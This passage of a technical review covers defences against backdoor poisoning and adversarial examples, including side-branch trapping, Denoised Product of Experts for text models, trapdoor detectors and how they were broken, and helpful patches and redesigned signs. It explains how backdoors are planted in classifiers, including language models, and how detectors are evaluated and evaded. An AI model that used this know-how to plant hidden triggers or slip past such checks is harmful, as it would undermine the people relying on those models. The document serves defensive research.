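In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, fixed equal weights stopped the attack, but clean accuracy was only 82.2%. With a fixed weight of 0.9 on the main network, clean accuracy was 88.7% and the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time. The entropy rule reached 89.8% clean accuracy and reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. However, swapping the rule's two weights still stopped the attack and lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the direction of the rule matters less than one would expect from the explanation.

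#### Keeping the two paths apart

The side branch is also certain about poisoned images, so the rule sends those to the main network too. To stop the main network from learning the trigger from them, Zhu and colleagues add four terms to the loss. With descriptive names in place of the paper's symbols, the total is

L = L_class + L_feature + α L_prediction + L_cross + L_keep

- L_class is the ordinary loss on the combined prediction.
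- L_feature is the similarity between the two paths' features for the same image. Training lowers the total loss, so this term pushes the features apart.
- L_prediction is minus the distance between the two predictions, and α sets how much it counts.
- L_cross is the similarity between each path's features and the other path's average features for the same label in the previous epoch.
- L_keep is minus the similarity between the side branch's features and its own earlier average. It holds the branch to what it has already learned.

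The first epoch uses only L_class so that the side branch can learn the trigger. With all four extra terms, five attacks on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 0.5%. Leaving out any one term raised the average to between 30.1% and 89.1%.

After training, the defender deletes the side branch and keeps the main network. This requires no clean images or further training. The table compares the main network with one trained normally on the same poisoned data. In all four cases, the attacker poisoned 10% of the images or, for some label-consistent attacks, a share of the target class.

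| Data and network | Attacks | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.50% | 93.44% | 94.54% | 0.44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5 | about 75% | 74.36% | about 96% | 0.01% |
| German road signs, 16-layer network | 7 | 96.90% | 96.14% | 91.29% | 0.07% |
| ImageNet, large vision transformer | 1 | 81.55% | 81.79% | 97.27% | 0.08% |

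On CIFAR-10, the competing defense with the next-best clean accuracy reached 92.92%, and attacks against it had an average success rate of 4.32%. One training run with Trapping and Removing took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training and 3,360 for Proactive Defensive Backdoor.

#### What the main network does with a triggered image

Even when the attack success rate is low here, the main network may fail to recognise the object in a triggered image. In one poisoned image that Zhu and colleagues examined under BadNets, the side branch gave the target class a probability above 0.9999, while the main network was even more certain of a different wrong class. Because the less certain path gets the larger weight, the side branch received almost all of the weight, and the combined prediction matched the false label. This left L_class with nothing to correct, so the main network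 could predict any class except the target.

According to the paper, this is common. The evaluation covers clean accuracy and attack success rate but not robust accuracy, so it is unclear how often this happens at test time.

The clean results also hide a loss of accuracy in the target class. Zhu and colleagues compared each class's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of a network trained on clean data. Accuracy on the target class fell from 90.8% to 84.4%, while the other nine classes changed by between −2.8 and +2.0 points. This is probably because the side branch soon assigns every image to the target class, so the main network has to learn real members of that class while L_prediction pushes it away from the right answer.

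### The same idea in text classifiers

Some defences for language models came earlier and borrow from work on natural shortcuts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, trained a full language model together with a shallow one made from the first few layers of the same design. Their method, Denoised Product of Experts, multiplies the two predictions instead of averaging them:

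combined = softmax(log p + β log b)

Here p is the main model's prediction, b is the shallow model's, β sets the shallow model's weight, and softmax rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the combined probability of a class is proportional to p × b.

This protects the main model by weakening the push it gets from poisoned examples. In the earlier two-input model, each poisoned example pushed the trigger's weight up in proportion to 1 − p. In the product, the push on the main model is one minus the combined probability of the false label. Suppose the main model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. On its own, it would get a push of 0.5 towards the false label. If the shallow model already gives that label 0.99, the combined probability is also 0.99, and the push falls to 0.01. After training, the defender uses the main model alone.

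"Denoised" refers to standard techniques for training with unreliable labels. The method adds them because many poisoned texts have false labels. Liu and colleagues tried four such techniques, and none was consistently the best.

On news articles, the four versions of the defence cut the success rate of a rephrasing attack from 99.8% to between 0.05% and 15.2%. This kind of attack had escaped He and colleagues' word and grammar filters. On offensive tweets, the defence also cut the success rate of an attack that mixed inserted words, inserted sentences and rephrasing, from 98.9% to between 5.9% and 11.0%.

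Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model trained without poisoned data gave triggered texts the target label. For rephrased film reviews, this baseline was 25.2%. Rephrasing can make a review harder to classify, and with only two classes, many errors result in the target label. One version of the defence had a rate of 23.0%, which is higher than the rates for images but shows no measurable effect of the backdoor.

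In *Setting the Trap*, another defence from 2023, Tang, Yuan and colleagues let a language model's shallow layers absorb the backdoor and discourage the deeper ones from learning it. They call this a honeypot, a security term for a decoy that attracts attackers. Security researchers also use the word for weaknesses that a designer plants to catch adversarial examples, but theirs absorbs poisoned training data.

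#### Why fine-tuning is easier to defend

Text attacks usually poison the data for fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on other data learns a new task. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes the trigger easier to trap. A clean pretrained network has already learned many useful features, so the main path fits clean examples easily and the trigger is the main thing left to learn. In their plots of CIFAR-10 image features, poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in a pretrained network but were mixed in with clean ones in a network trained from random weights.

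In a fine-tuned vision transformer, a side branch of one block reduced the attack success rate to 2.7%, and branches of three, six or nine blocks reduced it to less than 0.1%. Networks trained from scratch were much more sensitive to the branch's size.

The ImageNet result in the table above comes from fine-tuning, with BadNets as the only attack. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would work on a dataset that large if training started from random weights.

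Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with Tang and colleagues' honeypot on a VGG-16 network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. A white-square trigger succeeded 8.81% of the time with the honeypot and 0.01% with the side branch. For a black-line trigger, the rates were 10.81% and 0.14%. They attribute the difference to the honeypot's shallow layers, which stay in the network and can still affect its predictions, whereas their method deletes the whole side branch.

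### Where a trap can fail

#### Subtle triggers

Simple triggers such as BadNets patches fell into the trap whatever the size of the branch. WaNet's warps and the input-aware triggers were different:

| Side branch | WaNet success rate | Input-aware success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two layers, as used in the main tests | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two layers, without the component that picks out image regions | 81.4% | 88.1% |
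| Three layers | 80.4% | 65.2% |

A weak branch does not reliably capture these triggers. A stronger branch captures the input-aware trigger well, but its certainty gives the main network most of the weight on poisoned images, so the main network learns the trigger from them.

The defence was similarly sensitive to α, the strength of the push between the two predictions. On the road signs, the defence kept failing until the researchers raised α to 2. On CIFAR-10, a value above 1 made one label-consistent attack more successful.

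These results are a practical problem because a defender with no triggered images can't measure the attack success rate, and so can't tell whether a setting works. Zhu and colleagues provide a rule for matching the branch to the network and suggest adjusting it for new attacks, but the defender would first have to know that an attack had got through.

Denoised Product of Experts partly solves the problem of choosing β. It selects training texts as probably poisoned if the shallow model is very confident on them and the main model is not, and as probably clean if the pattern is reversed. The defender can then choose β by comparing the main model's accuracy on the two groups. This works only if the shallow model has learned the trigger.

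#### Genuine features that are easy to learn

A shallow side branch learns whatever is simple, which can include features of the task. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a trigger can look like any strong natural feature also applies here. If a single colour identified a class, the branch might absorb that colour along with a trigger, or instead of one.

Zhu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they poisoned only 1% of the images. The trigger was then harder to distinguish from easy clean features, and the main network lost some clean accuracy under BadNets and blended patterns. With no poisoned images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 91.2% to 90.4%. CIFAR-10's classes vary a lot in appearance, so accuracy might fall more on a task with simpler features.

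#### Attackers who know the defence

Zhu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, the network's design and the clean data but could not interfere with training. In one test, the attacker tailored the triggers so that a side branch would not learn them. On the attacker's own copy of the network, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time through the main path and 55.6% through the side branch. When the defender trained a new network on the same data with the defence, clean accuracy was 94.16% and the attack succeeded 0.01% of the time.

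Triggers designed to make the poisoned images slow to learn succeeded 0% of the time. When the attacker made the features of poisoned and clean images hard to separate, the attack succeeded 1.9% of the time, and clean accuracy was 90.0%.

The researchers' explanation is that triggers fitted to one network do not carry over to another that starts from different random weights. If so, the tailored attacks may have been weak. Training a network from scratch on the same images without the defence would show how strong they were, but the researchers report no such control. They do report that in the test with the tailored side branch, the defender's side branch still absorbed the poisoned images early in training. This suggests the trigger was still easy to learn and the attacker had failed to hide it from the new branch.

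### How much a near-zero success rate means

Papers on backdoor defences often report near-zero attack success rates. *SoK* surveyed 183 such defences from 2018 to 2025. More than 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who knew the defence. Only about 5% reported running times, although several defences proved too slow for ImageNet.

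In the paper's own experiments, only one of the 15 defences, Metasift, worked well on ImageNet. Metasift screens the data before training. It kept clean accuracy between about 66% and 80% and attack success at or below about 1%. On CIFAR-100, however, it left clean accuracy at about 12%, so success on a harder dataset did not guarantee success on an easier one.

The 15 also included an older trapping method, Trap and Replace (2022), which draws the backdoor into the last part of the network and replaces that part with one trained on clean images. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded about 7% of the time in one convolutional network and about 51% in a vision transformer. The survey used default settings throughout, which may have put some defences at a disadvantage, but a user who doesn't know the attack has little basis for choosing other settings.

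When *SoK* ran the same BadNets attack ten times on a ResNet-18, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. The tables for Non-Adversarial Backdoor and for Trapping and Removing give a single figure for each attack, with no measure of variation. Repeated runs would be especially useful there, since a different branch size could move WaNet's success rate from 1.3% to more than 80%.

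How well a repair method appears to work can depend on which attacks it is tested against. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, applied nine repair methods to CIFAR-10 networks backdoored by 12 published attacks. Each attack's success rate fell below 60% against at least one method. The researchers concluded that these attacks are well hidden in images or internal features but leave conspicuous traces in the weights. They then designed an attack that also reduces those traces. Its success rate averaged 91.7% after the four methods that remove suspicious units and 93.4% after the five that retrain the network, compared with 33.9% and 29.8% for BadNets.

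A defense can look much more effective than it is when tested only on familiar attacks. FT-SAM, one of the retraining methods, cut the success rates of ten of the 12 older attacks to below 6% and those of the other two to 24% or less, but the new attack still succeeded 80.1% of the time.

The attacker in these experiments controls the training and hands over a finished model, so the results do not directly test defences in which the defender trains the model. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attackers from their evaluation and leave attacks optimised during training to future work. They acknowledge that a side branch may have more difficulty capturing more complex attacks.

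## Planted weaknesses that catch adversarial examples

Adversarial examples work on unpoisoned classifiers, and most attempts to make classifiers withstand them have failed against stronger attacks. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed letting attackers find adversarial examples and then detecting them. The defender plants backdoors, called trapdoors, in their own classifier. An attacker searching for an adversarial example should then find a trapdoor before any natural weakness, and the resulting image should resemble the trapdoor closely enough for the defender to recognise it.

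### The signature and the threshold

The triggers follow the patch formula, with random noise as the pattern and a mask value of 0.1, so they are faint. To protect a single class, the researchers used a square of 6 × 6 pixels in the bottom right corner. To protect all classes, they gave each one its own trigger, made of five small squares scattered over the image. Training then minimises

L(F(x), y) + λ L(F(x + Δ), t)

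where x + Δ is the image with the trigger, t is the protected class and λ sets how much the trapdoor counts. This is an ordinary backdoor attack, carried out by the model's owner.

After training, the defender records the trapdoor's signature, the average activation pattern of images that carry the trigger:

S = E[g(x + Δ)]

Here g(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before it turns its scores into probabilities. The detector flags an input as adversarial if its activations point in nearly the same direction as the signature:

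g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖) > φ

The left side is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the directions match. With a signature of (1, 4), activations of (2, 8) would score 1 and activations of (4, 1) would score 0.47. The defender sets the threshold φ from clean images. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, φ is the similarity that 95% of them stay below. If every class has a trapdoor, the detector uses the signature of the network's predicted class.

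### Why a search tends to find the trapdoor

The two-input model from earlier shows why a trapdoor attracts attacks. With a planted weight of 8, its score is 4s + 8t. An attacker starts from a negative example with no trigger (s = −1, t = 0), which scores −4, and wants to reach zero with the smallest possible change. Raising t increases the score twice as much as raising s by the same amount. The smallest change that reaches zero raises t by 0.4 and s by 0.2, a distance of about 0.45. Without the trapdoor, the attacker must raise s by 1. Most of the change therefore goes into the planted input, which the defender monitors.

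But an attacker can still avoid the trapdoor by leaving t unchanged and raising s by 1, and a real network has thousands of inputs to choose from.

Standard attacks on a network take many small steps that each lower the loss for the target class. Shan and colleagues expected the trapdoor to create a large dip in that loss, and their measurements on German road signs fit that expectation. Adversarial images from six published attacks were clearly more similar to the signature than clean images were in networks with a trapdoor, but there was no clear difference in networks without one.

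### Detection rates

The table shows the results with a trapdoor in every class and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The detection column gives the lowest and highest rates across the six attacks.

| Task | Classes | Adversarial images detected | Clean accuracy without trapdoors | Clean accuracy with trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 94.1–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| German road signs | 43 | 95.6–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
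| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 94.8–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%. Attacks tuned to fool the network with high confidence were no harder to catch, although they reduced an earlier detector's success to less than 2%.

A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a system that rarely comes under attack. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 clean images, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

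The trapdoors did not make the networks themselves harder to fool. With the detector switched off, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as on networks without trapdoors. Training had added a cue unrelated to the task but had not reduced the network's reliance on its existing non-robust features. The detector can reject an altered stop sign, but neither it nor the network can then identify the image as a stop sign.

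### What the theorem leaves out

Shan and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Suppose the trapdoor works on at least a share 1 − μ of images, and let A(x) be the attacker's altered version of x. If

cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1,

then the attack reaches the target class with a probability of at least 1 − μ. A second version allows the attacker's images to come from a different source than the defender's. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two sources, the bound falls to 1 − (μ + ρ). A trapdoor that works 97% of the time would guarantee 92% with ρ = 0.05.

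The theorem therefore shows that an attack resembling the trapdoor will succeed. Detection depends on the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved this, and rely instead on experiments with the six attacks.

In other tests, the attackers knew about the trapdoors. Some removed the trapdoor from their own copy of the network and searched that copy for adversarial examples. These images fooled the deployed network at most 6.7% of the time. Images made with the original network, before the defender added a trapdoor, fooled it at most 3% of the time. Testing how often images made with one clean network fool another, separately trained clean network would show how much of this protection comes from the trapdoor.

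### The partial break

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking such defences, obtained the code before publication. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reports that the detector caught none of his adversarial images, even at a false-alarm rate of 10%. He changed each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, the defence's own limit. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, from at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. Guessing would give 0.5, so the detector rated his images as less suspicious than real photographs. The work took him two and a half hours from first opening the code.

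Carlini's attack broke the defense by exploiting the gap in the theorem. The six published attacks optimized only for reaching the target class, so they used the planted weakness, which was the easiest way to get there. Carlini's attack also optimized for avoiding detection, and the permitted changes allowed enough other ways to reach the target class.

Keeping the signature secret did not protect the defence either. In the threat model, the attacker has access to the network but not the detector, and Carlini found that an attacker could learn enough about the signature from the network alone to evade the detector.

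He called the break partial because it applied only to the basic version of the defence. Shan and colleagues changed the defence before their paper appeared, and he did not test the new version.

Shan and colleagues agree on the main point, saying that two attacks they developed with Carlini, who approached them after the paper's acceptance, effectively broke the basic defence. On MNIST, an attacker who knew the trapdoor got past both the network and the detector nearly 90% of the time. Shan and colleagues then compared only a random 5% of the network's activations with the signature, and the defender can keep changing which 5% is used. This lowered the attacker's success rate to about 40%. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signature, combining this measure with several trapdoors per class brought the success rate below 40%.

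Carlini writes that the changes mitigate his attack. Shan and colleagues more cautiously call the results preliminary, which seems right because about four in ten attacks still succeeded.

### Later attacks and versions

The changes did not protect the defence against the attack in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021). The researchers tested the defence on CIFAR-10 and describe the version they attacked as including the random selection of activations. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, their attack succeeded every time, compared with 2% of the time in the original evaluation. Even with a threshold that would reject half of all clean images, they report success rates of 92% and 93% in their table, but more than 99.9% in their text. The defence's designers confirmed that the images evaded detection.

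Carlini was a co-author, and the attackers had full access to the detector, which the original threat model rules out. However, He, Zhu and colleagues report in *Feature-Indistinguishable Attack to Circumvent Trapdoor-Enabled Defense* that an attack without such access also circumvented several configurations and variants of the defense. Their adversarial images produced activations like those of genuine images of the target class, so it would be hard for a detector that uses only activations to reject them without also rejecting genuine ones.

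In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) nevertheless repeat the 2020 claims in their entry on trapdoors and do not mention the breaks there.

The idea also spread to text, where some attacks look for a short phrase that changes the classification of almost any input. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) plants phrases for these attacks to find. In its example, the defender adds "queen gambit" to negative texts, labels them positive, and trains a second network to recognise the planted phrases. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) reports that this detector still caught the two previously known attacks when the defender had planted a normal number of phrases, and presents a new attack meant to evade detection.

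#### Is detection easier than classification?

Detecting an altered image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is small if computing time doesn't matter. Suppose a detector works against every change up to size ε. It can then serve to build a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2:

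1. If the detector accepts the image, use the network's label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search will find something because the unaltered original is within ε/2. Anything it finds is within ε of the original, and a working detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the result lets researchers check whether a detector's claims are plausible. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Tramèr blames this mainly on researchers testing their detectors only against fixed attacks.

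Trapdoors were not among the 14, but the same check works for them. Tramèr's lower bound for the claimed accuracy is

1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images)

For CIFAR-10 and attacks limited to 8 out of 255 per pixel, this gives 1 − (0.05 + 0.027 + 0.131) = 0.79. The best classifier Tramèr cites for changes half that size also reached about 79%. The trapdoor results could therefore have been correct, but they implied that a network without adversarial training could match the best adversarially trained one, which was a good reason to test it with stronger attacks.

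### Shipping a model with a known backdoor

The defense has modest direct drawbacks. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most, and training took up to 50% longer. The larger drawback is that the model now contains working backdoors. In these experiments, each trigger produced its target class at least 97% of the time.

If a trigger leaks while the detector is running, the trigger alone is of limited use to an attacker, because the defender computed the signature from images that carry the trigger. But the leak helps an attacker work out the signature and avoid it, as in the MNIST attack that succeeded nearly 90% of the time.

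The risk is greater when the model runs without its detector, for instance because someone has copied the model file or reused some of its layers for another task. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoor can partly survive such reuse. Without the detector, a leaked trigger would work on almost any image, so the attacker would not need to search for an adversarial example. The face network would have a trigger for each of the 1,283 people an intruder might want to impersonate. These triggers are faint digital patterns, though, so using one in front of a camera would probably be harder than adding it to an image file.

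Shan and colleagues say that the owner can reset the trapdoor and the detector after a leak. This requires retraining the network and replacing every copy in use. Any copy the owner can't reach will still respond to the old trigger.

An attacker can also recover a trigger without a leak. AI-Guardian, a 2023 defence against adversarial examples, uses a secret trigger and a secret rule for changing the labels, much like Proactive Defensive Backdoor. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered the secrets of all 100 networks he trained for the test. He used only the underlying model and the defended system's answers to his queries, although AI-Guardian's designers had argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the trigger. GPT-4, a language model, wrote all the attack code from his instructions. The attack reduced the defence's robustness from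 a claimed 98% to 8%, and the designers acknowledged the break. AI-Guardian depends on its secret more heavily than trapdoors do, so this attack is only indirect evidence about trapdoors.

Trapdoors also complicate checks for hostile backdoors. One such check, Neural Cleanse, looks for a few target classes that are unusually easy to reach. When Shan and colleagues ran it on networks with a trapdoor in every class, it found none of the trapdoors. They count this as a strength, since attackers can't easily locate the trapdoors and remove them. It is a drawback for someone buying a model, because the same check could presumably miss a hostile trigger among the defensive ones.

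## Cues added to the object being recognised

The search that produces an adversarial patch can also produce a helpful one. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, consider designers who control the objects as well as the classifier, such as a drone operator who can repaint a landing pad or a factory owner who can mark the parts a robot has to recognise. Salman and colleagues use a trained network to work out the pattern, because networks rely partly on features other than those that make, for example, a bright yellow pad easy for people to see.

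### Reversing the sign

An attacker who alters an image x with correct label y looks for the permitted change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The designer looks for the one that makes it as small as possible:

adversarial: the δ in Δ that maximises L(F_θ(x + δ), y)

unadversarial: the δ in Δ that minimises L(F_θ(x + δ), y)

The noise in *Unlearnable Examples* also lowers the loss, but it is meant to spoil a network that trains on it. Here the weights θ stay fixed, and the network never trains on the cue.

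The designer controls only a sticker or a surface, so the pattern has to work from many angles and in many scenes, like Brown and colleagues' patch. The procedure for a patch for one class, such as "tiger", is:

1. Start with a square of random pixels.
2. Take training images of tigers.
3. Put the square on each image at a random position, size and angle.
4. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel of the square.
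5. Move every pixel value by the same small step, up or down, whichever lowers the loss.
6. Repeat with new images until the loss stops falling.

Ideally the square would always go on the tiger, but most datasets don't record where the object is in the picture, so the square can land on the background.

For a solid object, the designer can optimise the whole surface instead. This requires a three-dimensional computer model of the object and a set of background pictures, but no photographs of the object itself:

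1. Wrap a flat image of random pixels, the texture, around the model.
2. Choose a random background, position and orientation.
3. Use rendering software to draw the object, and paste it onto the background.
4. Run the network on the result and calculate the loss for the correct class.
5. Trace the loss back from the pixels of the picture to the points of the texture they came from, and adjust those points to lower it.

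The last step is approximate because it accounts for where each point of the texture ends up in the picture but not for lighting.

### Results on photographs

On ImageNet, a patch one-twentieth the size of the image raised accuracy by 26.3%. This figure makes sense either as a relative increase for ResNet-50, the network named in the main text, or as a gain in percentage points for the smaller ResNet-18, which the appendix names for some of the ImageNet tests. Moayeri and colleagues, who used networks from the same collection, give ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy as 75.8%, so a gain of 26.3 points would take it above 100%. ResNet-18 starts at 69.8%. On either reading, accuracy with the patch was about 96%.

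Salman and colleagues then corrupted the patched images in 15 ways, including noise and blur. A patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although neither the patch nor the network had been trained on these corruptions. The corruptions damaged the patch as well as the object, so the network must still have been able to recognise the pattern when it could not recognise much of the object.

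The optimised patches did better than two simpler cues. One was a small copy of the training image that the network classified with the lowest loss, which tests whether the patch does more than add a second picture of the object. The other was a QR code for each class, read by ordinary QR software. The QR result depends partly on the software and on the codes being small and randomly rotated. The tests did not include AprilTags, which are markers common in robotics.

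In a further comparison, which resembles a benign backdoor, the researchers gave each class a fixed square of random noise and trained a network on images that carried these squares. This network was less accurate under every corruption than an ordinary network given images with patches optimised for it.

### Simulated vehicles and printed patches

The researchers optimised textures for a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a trailer truck, and placed the objects in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft. They viewed each object from 1,000 camera positions at each of five locations in a simulated city. The network recognised all four more often with the optimised texture, in both clear and bad weather. The researchers also tested a plain white warplane, because the ordinary one was hard to see in the simulator, but the network recognised it less often than the ordinary one.

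According to the paper, a ResNet-50 guided the design of the textures and a ResNet-18 classified the simulated views. If so, the textures also worked on a network they were not made for, though a closely related one.

In another simulation, a drone had to land using a downward-facing camera. A network estimated the landing pad's position relative to the drone, and a controller steered the drone towards the pad. With an optimised pattern on the pad, the drone landed faster and missed less often, including in heavy weather.

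The physical test used four objects and patches from an ordinary inkjet printer. The researchers photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without its patch:

| Object | Recognised without the patch | Recognised with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Eggnog container | 22% | 44% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |

Altogether, the number of correct answers rose from 27 to 48 out of 72. Most of the gain came from the racing car. For the coffee pot and the warplane, the gain was three photographs each.

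### Frames for several networks

A designer may not know which network will see the object. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, tested how well a patch made for one network works on others. Their patches are frames that surround the object and take up a fifth of the image. The table shows accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images with their own version of the patch:

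| Frame made for | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ShuffleNet | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 92.67% | 94.65% | 92.33% | 93.65% |
| VGG-16 | 99.98% | 84.03% | 69.85% | 77.64% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.44% | 99.93% | 83.37% | 78.45% |
| ShuffleNet | 62.30% | 89.57% | 99.96% | 76.41% |
| MobileNet | 71.16% | 86.13% | 74.51% | 99.99% |

Each frame made the network it was made for almost perfect and every other network worse than it was with no frame. Some of the loss may come from covering the edges of the picture. But if a factory marked its parts for one network and later replaced that network, the new one could recognise the marked parts less well than unmarked ones.

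Wang and colleagues therefore make a frame in two stages. They first optimise it on an otherwise empty image, so that a pattern-extraction network M assigns the frame alone to the class k:

minimise −log P_M(k | frame)

Then they adapt a separate copy of the frame to each of four networks, using photographs of the class, and pull the shared frame towards these copies. With δ for the shared frame, δ_i for the copy adapted to network i, and x ⊕ δ for the photograph with the frame added, this step minimises the average over the networks of

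‖G(x ⊕ δ) − G(x ⊕ δ_i)‖²

G is the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly the values at different places in the image are related. The researchers hope that these overall relationships matter to all networks, even if each network responds to different details.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the four networks scored between 50% and 55% without a frame and between 76% and 91% with the shared one. With unadversarial patches optimised on the same four networks, they scored between 36% and 70%. The frame was made using these four networks, so the result shows that one pattern can work for four known networks, but not that it would work for an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues say that results on unseen networks also improved as they used more networks to make the frame, but the main paper gives no figures for this.

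They also printed frames for three traffic signs and took nine photographs of each sign in each of four conditions: ordinary conditions, snow, bright light and with an adversarial patch attached. Of the 108 photographs, a ResNet classified 51 correctly without a frame, 75 with the shared frame and 46 with an unadversarial patch. The frame clearly helped. The evidence against the unadversarial patch is weaker, because its result differs from that with no patch by only five photographs and a competing team ran the test.

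### Reading the label off the sticker

A tiger patch goes only on pictures of tigers, so whoever attaches it must already know the correct label. The network may then be classifying the picture by the patch instead of recognising the animal. Salman and colleagues come close to this objection when they remark that a designer who controls every pixel could simply encode the correct label in the image.

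Nothing in the training procedure prevents the network from recognising the patch instead of the tiger. The tiger patch is trained only on photographs of tigers, so a pattern that made every photograph look like a tiger to the network would score as well as one that helped only with real tigers. The first stage of Wang and colleagues' method is even meant to produce a frame that a network can classify with no object present. In their heat maps, the highlighted area spread outwards after they added the frame. They take this to mean that the network was using more of the whole image, but one would also expect it if the network was using the frame.

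A direct test would be to put the patch on the wrong object, such as a tiger patch on a bus. If the network then classified the bus as a tiger, the patch would have replaced recognition of the object. Salman and colleagues report no such test, though Brown and colleagues' toaster patch shows how far an optimised patch can override the rest of the scene.

A weaker patch might help a network recognise an object without overriding the evidence from the object itself. Suppose the network's score for "landing pad" is 4s + 3t, where s is the evidence from the object and t is 1 if the patch is present. In clear weather, s is +1 for a pad and −1 for an ordinary roof. Suppose also that fog reduces these values to +0.1 and −0.1 but leaves the patch readable.

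| Object and weather | Probability of "landing pad" without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pad, clear | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pad, fog | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Roof, clear | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Roof, fog | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The patch doesn't make the network mistake the roof for a pad in clear weather, but it does in fog, which is the main reason for having a patch. When the object is hard to see, the network can't both get a large benefit from the patch and use the object to check whether the patch is in the right place.

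This drawback may be acceptable for a landing pad or a factory part. The owner already knows what the object is and only needs the machine to find it or tell it apart from a few others. The owner also decides where the patches go. The objection is weaker in the landing test, because the answer was the pad's position relative to the drone. That position changes from picture to picture, so nobody could have printed it on the pad.

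The method cannot help when the object's class is unknown, as with a skin lesion or an animal crossing the road. A patch can also become outdated, so a robot that relies on patches might accept a part that has since broken, or a crate that still has the patch for its previous contents. Because the pattern is visible, an outsider could photograph it and put a copy on another roof. Where a wrong answer would be dangerous, the system needs another way to check that the patch is on the right object, such as using the pad's known location.

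### Redesigning road signs

Road signs are a special case because they are already labels. A red octagon means "stop" only because the authorities agreed that it should. If they added a colour to the standard, that colour would be as much a part of the sign's meaning as the shape is, so it would be a task feature.

Yang (2024), in *RED*, uses the fact that the manufacturer knows what each sign means. Each kind of sign gets its own background, a grid of coloured squares. The classifier looks at many small parts of the sign separately and takes a majority vote, so a sticker can corrupt only some of the votes. This works only if each part contains enough information to identify the sign. Training therefore adjusts the colours and the classifier together to minimise

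the sum of L(F(g_j(x_i)), y_i) over all signs i and all parts j

where x_i is a sign with its class's grid and g_j hides everything except part j. With only 13% of the sign visible, accuracy on a set of US signs was 50% for the current designs and 96% with a grid of three by three squares. For German signs, the increase was smaller, from 48% to 61%, but with 20% visible it was from 71% to 98%.

Voting alone was 63% accurate on US signs with an adversarial patch covering 30% of the sign, and voting with the new grids was 95% accurate. Yang also printed eight of the redesigned signs and photographed each about 50 times in different weather and light. Accuracy under the various attacks was between 93% and 99%. Oddly, voting alone did better on US signs with adversarial stickers (88%) than on clean ones (82%). The sticker attack was evidently not well suited to defeating the vote, although another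 attack in the paper, which spreads several small patches over the sign, was designed to do so.

The coloured grids may mean little to drivers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024, revised 2025) changes only the symbols on the signs and their colours. It first picks the best of several drawings for each symbol, such as different outlines of a bicycle. It then alternates between adversarial training of the network and small changes to the colours that lower the loss on attacked images.

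The tests used seven kinds of sign in computer-generated scenes:

| Attack on a ResNet | Accuracy under attack, original signs | Accuracy under attack, new signs | Clean accuracy, original signs | Clean accuracy, new signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel | 49.25% | 74.43% | 87.84% | 93.47% |
| Stickers covering about 5% of the image | 67.53% | 83.86% | 95.81% | 97.11% |

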